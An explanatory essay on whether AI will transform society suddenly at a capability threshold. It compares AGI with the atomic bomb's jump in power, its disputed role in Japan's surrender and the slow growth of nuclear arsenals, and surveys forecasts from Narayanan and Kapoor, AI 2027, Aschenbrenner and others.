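# Would AI change society suddenly on reaching a capability threshold? The comparison with nuclear weapons and the case for gradual effects

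## What would it mean for AI to change society suddenly?

Many people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to reach a level of ability, usually called artificial general intelligence or AGI, after which the economy, national security and the balance of power between states change within a few years or less. Others, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect no such moment. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its large effects to take decades. Governments can respond to gradual change by watching jobs and prices and adjusting as they go, but they have to prepare for a sudden change before they see any effects.

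The atomic bomb is the usual comparison because the Trinity test of July 1945 clearly marked its arrival, and because many people credit it with ending World War II the following month and reshaping relations between states soon after. People who treat AGI as a similar milestone expect its arrival to be similarly clear and its effects similarly quick.

### Three claims in one prediction

The prediction of a sudden change usually combines three separate claims. The first is that AI systems will become much more capable all at once. The second is that, past some level of capability, a small improvement will change society far more than an improvement of the same size did before. The third is that the effects will arrive within months or a few years of the capability, rather than over decades.

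Driverless taxis show how each claim can be true without the other two. Suppose one software update takes a taxi from a serious mistake every hundred kilometres to one every thousand. Its capability has jumped, but it still makes far too many mistakes to run without a driver, so the company keeps paying drivers and the passengers notice little.

Now suppose the software gets slightly better every month for years, until regulators decide that the car no longer needs a driver. The last small improvement removes the company's largest cost, so the effect rises sharply at that level of capability even though capability itself rose gradually. The wider change may still take decades if the company has to get a permit in each city and households keep their own cars until they wear out.

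In a third version, the driver stays, the software improves slowly, and each update reaches every taxi overnight. Each month's improvement prevents a few more collisions that same month. The effects come without delay, but there is no jump and no threshold at which the software starts to make a special difference.

A sudden impact is a large change in society that comes within months or a few years of AI reaching a capability, too fast for institutions to adjust. Something would have to make the change so large in so short a time. That could be a jump in capability, a capability level past which the effects rise sharply, or smooth but extremely fast improvement.

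Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, draw a similar distinction in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They separate "takeoff", the speed at which capabilities improve once AI reaches roughly human level, from the speed at which those capabilities change the economy. They point out that either can be fast while the other is slow. AI companies might make rapid progress inside their laboratories with no immediate economic effect, which worries some observers because outsiders would see little of it. Or firms might adopt a series of modest improvements so quickly that the economy changes a great deal.

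### Capability, thresholds and AGI

A capability is what an AI system can do on specified tasks, such as translating a contract or finding the fault in a program. It is separate from what people use the system for and what they allow it to do. For example, a model might be able to diagnose an illness as well as a doctor, but the laws of a country might forbid it to prescribe anything.

The phrase "capability threshold" has two meanings. In the debate over sudden change, it means a level at which AI's effects on society are supposed to change sharply. AI companies also use it for a level that triggers their safety measures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that sets such levels, and Sarma and colleagues note that the triggers are specific dangerous capabilities rather than general intelligence. Anthropic's policy, for example, has listed the ability to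 carry out AI research autonomously. A model can cross a company's safety threshold without any visible effect on society, because the company chose that level to mark when it should take more care.

Gradual change is compatible with some kinds of threshold. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe plans for an early warning system that would detect when AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) cross capability thresholds for large real-world effects in particular fields. They regard crossing such a threshold as necessary for these effects but not always sufficient, so the effects could come long after AI agents cross it.

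AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technological progress, defines a discontinuity in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* as an advance well above what the earlier trend would predict. This is stricter than the common use of the word for any fast progress. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same gain. If a test score has risen by 10 points a year for a decade and the next system gains 50 points, the discontinuity is worth five years. The group gives the example of a 2007 advance in computer chess that was worth a bit over five years at the previous rate. It excludes the first step of any new measure, such as the number of scooters of a new brand, because going from zero to one is always an infinite improvement and therefore uninformative.

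In an acceleration, progress speeds up but no single step breaks with the one before, as when the yearly gains on that test go from 10 points to 12, then 15, then 19. The distinction matters for recursive self-improvement, one of the main arguments for sudden change, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. AI Impacts classes such a loop as an acceleration, strictly speaking, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. It adds that if growth became fast enough soon enough, people living through it could hardly tell it from a sudden jump.

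AGI is the hardest of these terms to define. Roughly, it means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ on which tasks, which people, and whether the test is existing skill or the ability to learn. Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, quotes several. OpenAI's best-known version requires "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The version from François Chollet, an AI researcher, requires a system that can efficiently learn skills its training data did not cover. Because AI has improved unevenly, with great strength on some tasks and odd failures on others, it could meet one definition years before it meets the next.

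Toner cites serious claims from April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, and other serious claims that it is still a decade or more away. She advises anyone who expects a "phase change" to drop the term AGI and name the milestone that would cause the change. Her candidates include the full automation of AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, and AI that could keep itself supplied with energy and chips without human help. Each would cause a different change in a different way, and a reader can ask whether each milestone is near and whether the change would follow.

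Some terms are defined by AI's effect on society. "Transformative AI", a term the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy introduced in 2016, means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Transformative AI therefore transforms society by definition, and the open question is which capabilities, if any, would be enough to do so.

### From a model to an effect

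Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that people use across most of the economy, like electricity or computing. Such a technology passes through three stages before it changes society much. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls the first stage "invention", the development of new methods such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The second is "innovation", the development of products that consumers and businesses can use. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and the third stage, "diffusion", is the wider process by which adoption spreads and institutions change to make use of the product. A review of the pair's work on Jotwell, a site where scholars recommend legal writing, gives an example from law in which a new version of a language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation,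 and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool.

After the firms have bought the tool, lawyers still have to learn which of its answers to check. A firm that bills by the hour has to decide what to charge for work that now takes ten minutes, and courts have to decide what they will accept in a filing. The economic and social effects that the argument is about, such as cheaper advice for clients or fewer openings for junior lawyers, come only after these steps.

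In the talk *AI as Normal Technology*, which shares its title with the essay, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, making four stages in all, and illustrates them with an example from software. The language model comes first, followed by a product, a code editor with AI built in. In early adoption, individuals make simple apps for themselves, and in adaptation, software might be tailored to each user. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor describe early adoption mainly as people learning to use a tool, which tends to be slow but predictable. Adaptation often depends on organisations and laws, and its timing is much harder to predict. They mention air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone involved knows the drawbacks of the delay.

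A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but the model's diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI first added "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

The stages also explain why two forecasts can look contradictory and both be right. Sarma and colleagues mark three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when widely used products include it; and when it starts to measurably affect productivity, jobs or security. An engineer who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on employment before 2045 are talking about different dates. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave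 a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Deployment accounts for some of those 69 years. The wording of the questions probably accounts for some too, since, according to the same report, different framings of a single definition can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

AI may pass through the stages faster than earlier technologies did. Sarma and colleagues note that software spreads through the internet almost instantly, and that a sufficiently capable system might help deploy itself. Some harms may occur before AI spreads widely, because a dangerous capability can do damage even when very few people have it.

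### Who expects what

The heads of several AI companies are among those who expect the fastest change. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026, and in January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years. These are forecasts of capability, and they are linked to sudden effects by a mechanism that he and others describe, in which models that are good at programming and research help build the next generation of models.

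The most detailed version of this view is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows AI from the systems of that year to the automation of AI research and then to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in most or all respects. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project expected self-improvement to begin in earnest within two to ten years. The group thinks people can control that speed. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making the laboratories more open and spreading power across more companies and countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

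In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, gave a reason to expect AI to affect society quickly, as well as to progress quickly. He argued that a sufficiently capable system would get past the usual obstacles to adoption because it could adapt to an organisation and learn on the job, much as a new employee does.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the obstacles to keep AI from changing society suddenly. In the guide, they say that they would expect slow effects even if capabilities continued to advance rapidly. They call AI a "normal technology", a term they apply to technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They also expect AI to have social effects that nobody foresees, as the car and social media did. Many economists agree that the effects will be gradual, and some expect less from AI than the two do. Narayanan and Kapoor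 describe their own expectations for jobs as towards the more aggressive end of the range among economists who study the subject.

Other writers take positions in between. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects continuous progress that ends in very rapid growth. The LessWrong essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes his prediction that AI capable of producing 50% growth in economic output will come before AI capable of producing 100% growth, probably by years rather than months or decades. Under a test he has proposed, a takeoff is "slow" if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow case would be far outside modern experience. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that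 this makes AI comparable to earlier tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there is much stable middle ground, because the two sides hold different theories of how technology changes society and a mixture of the two may contradict itself. They still wrote a joint statement with three *AI 2027* authors, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the most able people, and do nearly everything people do faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will broadly behave as a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if someone built and deployed it within the next decade.

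They disagree about whether that is likely. *AI 2027* forecasts that AI companies will more likely than not automate AI research and reach superintelligence within the decade. It predicts continuous progress up to that point, with a steep acceleration once AI does the research, so its case for sudden change depends on acceleration and quick effects and does not require a jump in capability. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can produce strong AGI in a laboratory alone. They argue that a system would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit how fast it could improve.

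## How sudden were the effects of the atomic bomb?

The atomic bomb made explosives thousands of times more powerful for their weight in one step. But American aircraft were already burning down Japanese cities with ordinary bombs, and historians still dispute what made Japan surrender. The nuclear arsenals behind the Cold War balance took more than a decade to build.

### The jump in explosive power

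Engineers measure an explosive's strength against the same weight of TNT. Katja Grace of AI Impacts reports in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as strong as TNT, but that the best explosive was about 4,500 times as strong by 1945 and about 5 million times as strong by 1960. The 1945 figure matches Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, which weighed a little under five tonnes and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT.

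AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures this jump in years of progress at earlier rates. If explosives had kept improving at the average percentage rate since gunpowder, they would have taken about 7,000 more years to match Fat Man. A straight-line trend, or one that leaves out gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years. The method slightly understates the jump because it counts the weight of the whole atomic bomb but, for other explosives, only the weight of the explosive material.

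The jump was so large because the bomb used a different source of energy. TNT releases energy by rearranging atoms, whereas an atomic bomb splits their nuclei. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that plutonium is about three million times as explosive as TNT by weight, and nothing in nature falls in between. Grace points out that the jump would have been huge even if physicists had started with weak nuclear bombs and steadily made them stronger. Less than seven years passed between the discovery of fission and the first test, so each of those years would still have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

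The atomic bomb may not have improved explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that building one more Fat Man bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or about $111,000 if the cost of the whole project is divided among the first nine bombs. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton at 1920 prices, with all figures in 2014 dollars. These estimates are rough. The price of a Fat Man bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission what his bomb had cost, and the pilot answered about $25 million. The TNT price also excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb. Ord agrees that the cost per unit of explosive power did not jump, but he adds that the atomic bomb may have been somewhat cheaper once delivery is included, since it needed only one aircraft.

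The people who built the bomb had worked towards it for years. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938, and Ord counts six and a half years from then to a working weapon. For the first half-year, the American government took no serious part. Over the next three years, it spent about $15 million on a slow-moving committee and some experiments. It committed fully in September 1942, and the Manhattan Project spent more than a hundred times that amount over the following three years.

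The Manhattan Project cost $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. About 60% of the money went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where enormous plants separated the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs from the common form. Another 20% went to Hanford in Washington State, whose reactors made plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory where physicists designed the bombs, received 4%. In June 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, almost one in a thousand Americans. Even so, its total cost was only as much as the United States spent on nine days of the war. Wartime secrecy hid nearly all of this work, which is partly why the bomb seemed sudden in August 1945.

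### One aircraft in place of hundreds

The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946), an official inquiry into what bombing had achieved, estimated that nine months of air attack on Japan killed about 330,000 civilians, roughly two thirds of them in conventional raids and the rest in the atomic bombings. The most destructive of these conventional raids was the fire raid on Tokyo on the night of 9 March 1945. The Survey's *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* compares the two atomic attacks with that raid and with the average of 93 attacks on Japanese cities.

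| | Hiroshima | Nagasaki | Tokyo, March 1945 | Average of 93 city raids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1 | 1 | 279 | 173 |
| Bomb load | 1 atomic bomb | 1 atomic bomb | 1,667 tons | 1,129 tons |
| Square miles destroyed | 4.7 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 1.8 |
| Killed and missing | 70,000–80,000 | 35,000–40,000 | 83,600 | 1,850 |
| Deaths per square mile destroyed | 15,000 | 20,000 | 5,300 | 1,000 |

The Tokyo raid destroyed more than three times as much area as the Hiroshima bomb and initially killed at least as many people. Later writers put Tokyo's death toll higher, with Sams (2015) giving more than 100,000 in *Saotome Katsumoto and the Firebombing of Tokyo*. Hiroshima's toll kept rising as people died of burns and radiation, and Ord puts it at 140,000 after five months. Which attack was deadlier therefore depends on how long afterward deaths are counted.

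The death tolls of fire raids varied widely. *Perdition*, a history of the March raid on Tokyo, reports that a month later 327 bombers burned out another 11.4 square miles of the city and killed 2,459 people. That is about 200 deaths per square mile, compared with 5,300 in March. The two atomic bombs killed far more people per square mile destroyed, and each needed only one bomber to carry it.

The Survey calculated that doing the same harm to Hiroshima with ordinary bombs would have taken about 210 B-29s, the largest American bombers. In its summary report on the Pacific war, included in *Strategic Bombing Surveys*, it used a figure of 220 and concluded that the atomic bomb multiplied a single bomber's destructive power by between 50 and 250. This is far less than the gain in explosive power, because the area a blast damages grows more slowly than its energy, roughly as the energy to the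 power of two thirds. The Hiroshima bomb released the equivalent of about 13,000 tons of TNT, some 1,300 times a B-29's usual ten-ton load, so by that rule it would damage about 120 times the area.

The Survey wrote that, with enough atomic bombs, the B-29s already in the Pacific could have destroyed every Japanese city of more than 30,000 people in a single day. But the United States had only two bombs ready in early August 1945. According to Ord, a third would have been ready about ten days after Nagasaki and a fourth ten days after that. The average fire raid already destroyed as much of a city as the Nagasaki bomb did, so at first the new weapon could have done little to speed up the destruction of Japan's cities.

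### Did the bomb make Japan surrender?

On 26 July 1945 the Allies issued the Potsdam Declaration, which called on Japan to surrender unconditionally. The six men on Japan's Supreme War Council agreed that the war should end, but split three against three over whether to accept these terms or hold out for better ones. The government hoped that the Soviet Union, still neutral toward Japan, would help negotiate a milder peace. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Early on 9 August Soviet forces attacked the Japanese army in Manchuria, and later that morning the United States bombed Nagasaki. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August.

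The historians Sadao Asada and Richard Frank argue that the bombing of Hiroshima did more than the Soviet attack to bring about Japan's surrender. They base this on what Japan's leaders did before the Soviet attack. In their reading of the evidence, Foreign Minister Togo asked the cabinet on 7 August to consider the Allied terms. On 8 August the emperor told Togo that such a weapon made it less and less possible to continue the war, and that night Prime Minister Suzuki told an aide that the next day he would give his views on ending it. Asada adds that the bomb was the greater shock because it struck Japan itself without warning, while the Soviet army attacked territory that Japan occupied abroad.

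Tsuyoshi Hasegawa (2007) argues instead, in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, that the emperor and his ministers would have sacrificed millions more Japanese to preserve the imperial system, and that the loss of another city did not change their calculations. Right after the cabinet meeting on 7 August, Togo was still following the old policy, and he cabled his ambassador in Moscow to urge him to get an answer about mediation. The Supreme War Council did not meet until 9 August, after the Soviet attack. According to Suzuki's biography, he made up his mind only when he heard of the invasion. In *The Winning Weapon?* (2007), Ward Wilson explains why a Soviet attack might have changed the leaders' calculations. They could hope for Soviet mediation, or they could hope to inflict such losses on an American invasion that the Allies would offer better terms. Both plans could still have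 worked after Hiroshima, but neither could work once the Soviet Union had joined the war.

Newer evidence supports Hasegawa on one point. Historians had long placed the emperor's conversation with Togo on the morning of 8 August. In *Reconsidering the Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the United States* (2025), Yasuaki Chijiwa, a researcher at a Japanese defence institute, notes that the official annals of the emperor's reign, published in 2014, put it at 4:40 that afternoon. A telegram had arrived from Moscow at noon with news that the Soviet foreign minister would see the Japanese ambassador that evening. So when the emperor asked Togo to end the war quickly, he may have meant that Togo should press on with mediation.

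Other evidence suggests that the bomb played a larger part. According to the Nuclear Museum, the emperor mentioned only the bomb when he announced the surrender to the public, although he mentioned the Soviet invasion in a later message to his troops. The Survey, which interviewed Japanese leaders after the war, found that the prime minister had used the fear of further atomic attacks to bring the emperor into the deadlocked discussion, which the emperor's decision then settled. The bomb may also have hastened the Soviet attack. In his diary for 17 July, quoted in *Learning from Truman's Decision*, President Truman expected Stalin to enter the war on 15 August and Japan to collapse when he did. Stalin attacked on 9 August, six days earlier than Truman expected and three days after Hiroshima.

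Hasegawa's account of 7 and 8 August is more convincing, since nobody has shown that Japan's government changed its policy before the Soviet attack. But that does not show how its leaders would have reacted to the Soviet attack alone. They decided to surrender with both the atomic bombing and the Soviet attack in mind, and several key witnesses gave their accounts years later, when they wanted to present the emperor as a peacemaker.

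Much of the disagreement is about timing. Chijiwa reports Asada's conclusion that Japan was very unlikely to surrender in August 1945 without the bombs. Hasegawa thinks the Soviet attack alone might have brought surrender before November, but the bombs alone would not have. The Survey thought Japan would have surrendered before the end of the year, and probably by November, without either the bombs or the Soviet attack. A few more months of war would have meant many more deaths. But Japan had already lost most of its navy and merchant fleet and could no longer protect its cities, so its surrender is weak evidence of what a handful of atomic bombs could have done to a country that was not already losing.

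### From a few bombs to a nuclear balance

One immediate effect of Hiroshima was that the Soviet Union expanded its own atomic programme. According to Ord, it did so as soon as the bombing proved that an atomic bomb would work at a cost a government could afford. Until then, nobody outside the American and British programmes could be sure of this.

The American arsenal grew slowly at first. Shortly after the war, officials estimated that they could produce roughly 16 to 18 bombs a year. According to declassified US government figures, the country had 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948, 170 in 1949 and 299 in 1950. AI Impacts quotes, at second hand, a lower count of four after the tests at Bikini Atoll in July 1946. Military planners wanted many more. In September 1945 the Manhattan Engineer District, the army organisation that ran the bomb project, told an air force general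 that he had overestimated the stock needed for a war because he had assumed that each bomb would destroy only four square miles.

These numbers limited what the United States could do with its monopoly. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin for almost a year. American bombs may have deterred Stalin from going further, but they did not prevent the blockade. The first Soviet test ended the monopoly in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Ord reports a common estimate that spying on the Manhattan Project saved the Soviet Union one to two years.

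Two later inventions made nuclear war a far greater threat. The first was the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms. The United States tested one in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in 1953 with a weaker design that drew most of its energy from fission. An American hydrogen bomb of 1954 was more than a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The second invention was the intercontinental missile, which the United States had by 1959 and the Soviet Union by 1960. Before these missiles, an attacker had to get bombers past the enemy's defences, and the Survey had warned in 1946 that heavy bombers could not operate for long much beyond the range of their fighter escorts. By 1960 the United States also had more than 18,000 nuclear weapons.

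Governments also had to work out what the weapons were for. The Survey expected the threat of immediate retaliation to deter attacks, but thought the United States would still need armies, navies and ordinary air forces. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), the political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of how nuclear weapons changed relations between states. He argued that once two countries can each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, neither can win a war in any useful sense. Both then have strong reasons to avoid crises, and a larger arsenal gains them little.

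Mutual assured destruction requires both sides to have enough weapons that can survive a first strike, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had enough of those in 1945 or 1950. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) dates mutual assured destruction to the late 1950s.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press doubt that the revolution ever happened in full. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), they observe that nuclear powers kept competing for allies, territory and better weapons, much as great powers had always done. They argue that this happened because it is hard to build a force that an enemy cannot destroy, and to keep it safe as the enemy's sensors and missiles improve. Jervis thought much of that competition was a mistake by governments that had not understood their situation. The two sides disagree about how much nuclear weapons changed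 international politics, but in both accounts the first bomb was not enough by itself to change how great powers dealt with each other.

### The same physics in a power station

Nuclear power uses the same reaction as the bomb, at a controlled rate, to boil water and turn a turbine. Physicists in Chicago ran the first reactor in December 1942, two and a half years before the first bomb test. The first nuclear plant to supply a public grid opened at Obninsk in the Soviet Union in 1954, and Britain opened a much larger one at Calder Hall in 1956. Nuclear plants produced only about 3% of the world's electricity in 1973. Their share peaked at about 17% in the mid-1990s and has since fallen to about 9%. France moved unusually fast after its government decided on a large building programme in 1974, but it still took about 15 years to get three quarters of its electricity from nuclear power.

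Each nuclear power plant took years to build and had to compete with coal on price. It also needed trained operators, fuel, a connection to the grid and a regulator's approval. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, many governments tightened their rules or stopped building new ones.

The bomb needed far fewer complements (other things that must be in place before a technology is useful), and the war had already supplied most of them. The Survey named control of the air and an adequate supply of bombs as the conditions for decisive atomic bombing. By August 1945 the United States controlled the air over Japan and had bases in the Mariana Islands, about 1,500 miles away, from which B-29s could reach Japanese cities. Adapting the bombers and training their crews took only 4% of the project's budget. The government was the only customer and did not need to make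 a profit. The bomb could also affect people who had not bought it, learned to use it or changed how they worked.

Grace warns that the bomb's jump in power is not a reason to expect a similar jump in AI. The bomb was so much more powerful than earlier explosives because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, and she sees no obvious equivalent in AI. Its first effects came quickly for a different reason: the United States already had what it needed to use the bomb, and its enemy did not have to agree. The closest parallel would be a use of AI that one government or company could prepare in secret, run on equipment it already owned and direct at people who had no choice. A use that depends on customers, regulators and retrained staff would be more like a nuclear power station.

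## Does AI share the features that made the bomb a turning point?

People who compare AGI with the atomic bomb usually assume that everyone will know when AGI has been built and that large effects will soon follow. Some want the United States to pursue AGI through a national programme like the Manhattan Project. Narayanan and Kapoor reject both assumptions and the proposal for a national programme.

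### The case for the comparison

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence is "more like nukes than the internet", mainly for military reasons. He expects it to follow soon after AGI and thinks it would probably make every current American weapon obsolete by the early 2030s. He also thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. He fears, for example, an adversary with superhuman hacking skills, or swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy a country's nuclear weapons before it could use them.

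Aschenbrenner accepts that AI has civilian uses, but points out that nuclear technology had them too. He also cites Boeing, which built long-range bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner. He expects superintelligence to follow the same order. Governments would use it for defence first, and companies would sell it freely once the danger had passed. If he is right, slow adoption by ordinary businesses is weak evidence against sudden change, because the military effects would come earlier.

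Aschenbrenner uses the Manhattan Project as a model of how a government comes to take a technology seriously. The physicist Leo Szilard foresaw the bomb before most of his colleagues, who at first ignored his warnings. After the American government set up a committee in 1939, Enrico Fermi, who later led the team that built the first reactor, got only $6,000 for his research. The government committed fully only once most scientists believed a bomb was possible. Aschenbrenner expects officials to start taking AGI seriously in the same way, and to have a government project running by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity. He does not think the government would have to nationalise the AI companies, which might work for the Defense Department on contract, as Boeing does.

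In another chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner calls the atomic bomb by itself "perhaps overrated" and says the step to the hydrogen bomb was arguably just as important. The slow growth of the early arsenals supports this view. But this version of the comparison puts much of the turning point after AGI. AGI would matter mainly because it could do the research that leads to superintelligence, so the comparison would depend on that research going quickly.

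A national AGI project soon gained official support. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its first recommendation. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress on the security risks of trade with China, voted for the report. They wanted the government to be able to sign multiyear contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted it to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill the government's orders first.

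The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, and said these systems would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are two different standards, since a system could equal a typical person in every field without surpassing the best in any. The recommendation includes no test for either, so it is unclear how Congress would know that the programme had succeeded.

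Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, supported the proposal by telling Reuters that, historically, countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power (Martina and Tong, 2024). This is an argument for using a technology well, which is different from inventing it first. Narayanan and Kapoor make almost the same point against a race to AGI. Drawing on the work of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, they say that a country gains more by spreading AI through its economy than by building the best model a few months early.

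Supporters of a government project have also warned about its difficulties. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated American AI companies and calls this too dangerous to let continue. Based on a year of research into how a national project might work, it also concludes that one would be hard to set up and keep secure.

President Trump used the comparison differently in November 2025. In his executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission*, he called for a national effort to speed up science, "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He told the Energy Department to bring federal supercomputers and scientific data together on one platform, train AI models on the data, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems in fields such as biotechnology,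 nuclear energy and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

The Genesis Mission order never mentions AGI. *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the mission's goal as doubling the productivity and impact of American science. Scientific American noted that the order set no budget and came amid massive cuts to federal research grants. Genesis draws on the Manhattan Project's prestige, but it has no single goal like building the bomb. Officials are supposed to review its list of problems every year, so it does not depend on AI crossing any particular threshold.

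### Would anyone know that AGI had arrived?

In "AGI is not a milestone", published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, in May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI. They think the bomb made sense as the goal of the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate. They expect AGI to lack both features.

The bomb's success was easy to recognise partly because a nuclear chain reaction has a physical threshold. When an atom of uranium or plutonium splits, it releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. Criticality is the point at which each split causes on average at least one more, so that the reaction sustains itself. Below that point it dies out. Physicists could calculate roughly how much material they needed to reach criticality and measure whether they had reached it, but nobody has found a comparable quantity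 for general intelligence.

On the second feature, Narayanan and Kapoor credit the bomb with more than its history supports. They say it helped end the war quickly and brought in a new world order, but historians dispute its part in Japan's surrender, and the nuclear balance took more than a decade to build. This strengthens their objection to the comparison, because even the bomb is a doubtful example of an invention that changed the world immediately.

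Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people would not recognise AGI when it arrived, because its definitions are flawed. They sort these definitions into three groups, based on an AI system's impact on the world, its internal workings or its behaviour in tests, and find a serious flaw in each.

OpenAI defines AGI by its impact, as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that any AI that met this definition would be important. But whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, and they expect society to refuse. Testing the system alone in a laboratory therefore could not show whether it met the definition. People would know only after AI had spread through the economy, when they would already be living with the effects that the milestone was supposed to predict.

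A definition based on internal workings might require AI to understand causes, make plans and learn new skills in the way people do. Researchers have no reliable way to check this by looking inside a model, so they judge by its behaviour. The best-known behavioural test is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Narayanan and Kapoor say that engineers always find a way to build systems that pass such tests without the humanlike qualities the tests were meant to detect. They also expect AI to have large effects long before it resembles a person in every respect.

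The most common definitions rely on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. For instance, the forecasting site Metaculus has a question on when machines will match human intelligence, which it settles using exam problems in mathematics, physics and computer science. Companies can tune their systems to do well on such a test without making them more useful at work.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the problem with an imaginary successor to OpenAI's o3, a model released in April 2025 and trained to search the web and use software tools while solving problems. The imaginary version does this perfectly. It always finds the right web page, and it can download and run any program it needs. It would beat every human at chess by downloading a chess program. It might therefore satisfy several definitions of AGI. Yet it could not learn a new skill from experience unless its makers retrained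 it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it would fail badly at many real tasks.

Their objection to benchmarks is weaker than their objections to the other definitions. Exam questions are a poor guide to usefulness, but a test built from long, realistic tasks might be a much better one. They answer that no test can reproduce the mess of the real world convincingly enough. That may be true of medicine or management, but it is less obviously true of programming, where much of the work already happens on a computer and a tester can run the result.

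The writer Jasmine Sun traces the history of the disagreement over how to define AGI in *agi (disambiguation)*, on jasmi.news. The researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularised the term in 2002, to set their ambitions apart from "narrow" AI that could do only one thing. Goertzel's definition at the time required some self-understanding and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In 2008 Legg and a colleague dropped the self-understanding requirement and defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. Another AI pioneer, Nils Nilsson, proposed measuring the share of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Sun finds that definitions have gradually moved towards things companies can measure and achieve. A recent version from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, requires only human-level work on increasingly complex problems "in many fields".

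Toner explains why this vagueness once did little harm. She compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single object from far away. When the best AI systems could only filter spam or read postcodes, pointing in the cloud's direction was enough. Today's best systems are inside the cloud, meeting some definitions of AGI but falling well short of others. Toner imagines three people using the term in one conversation. One means o3 with its tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without people, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, including consciousness.

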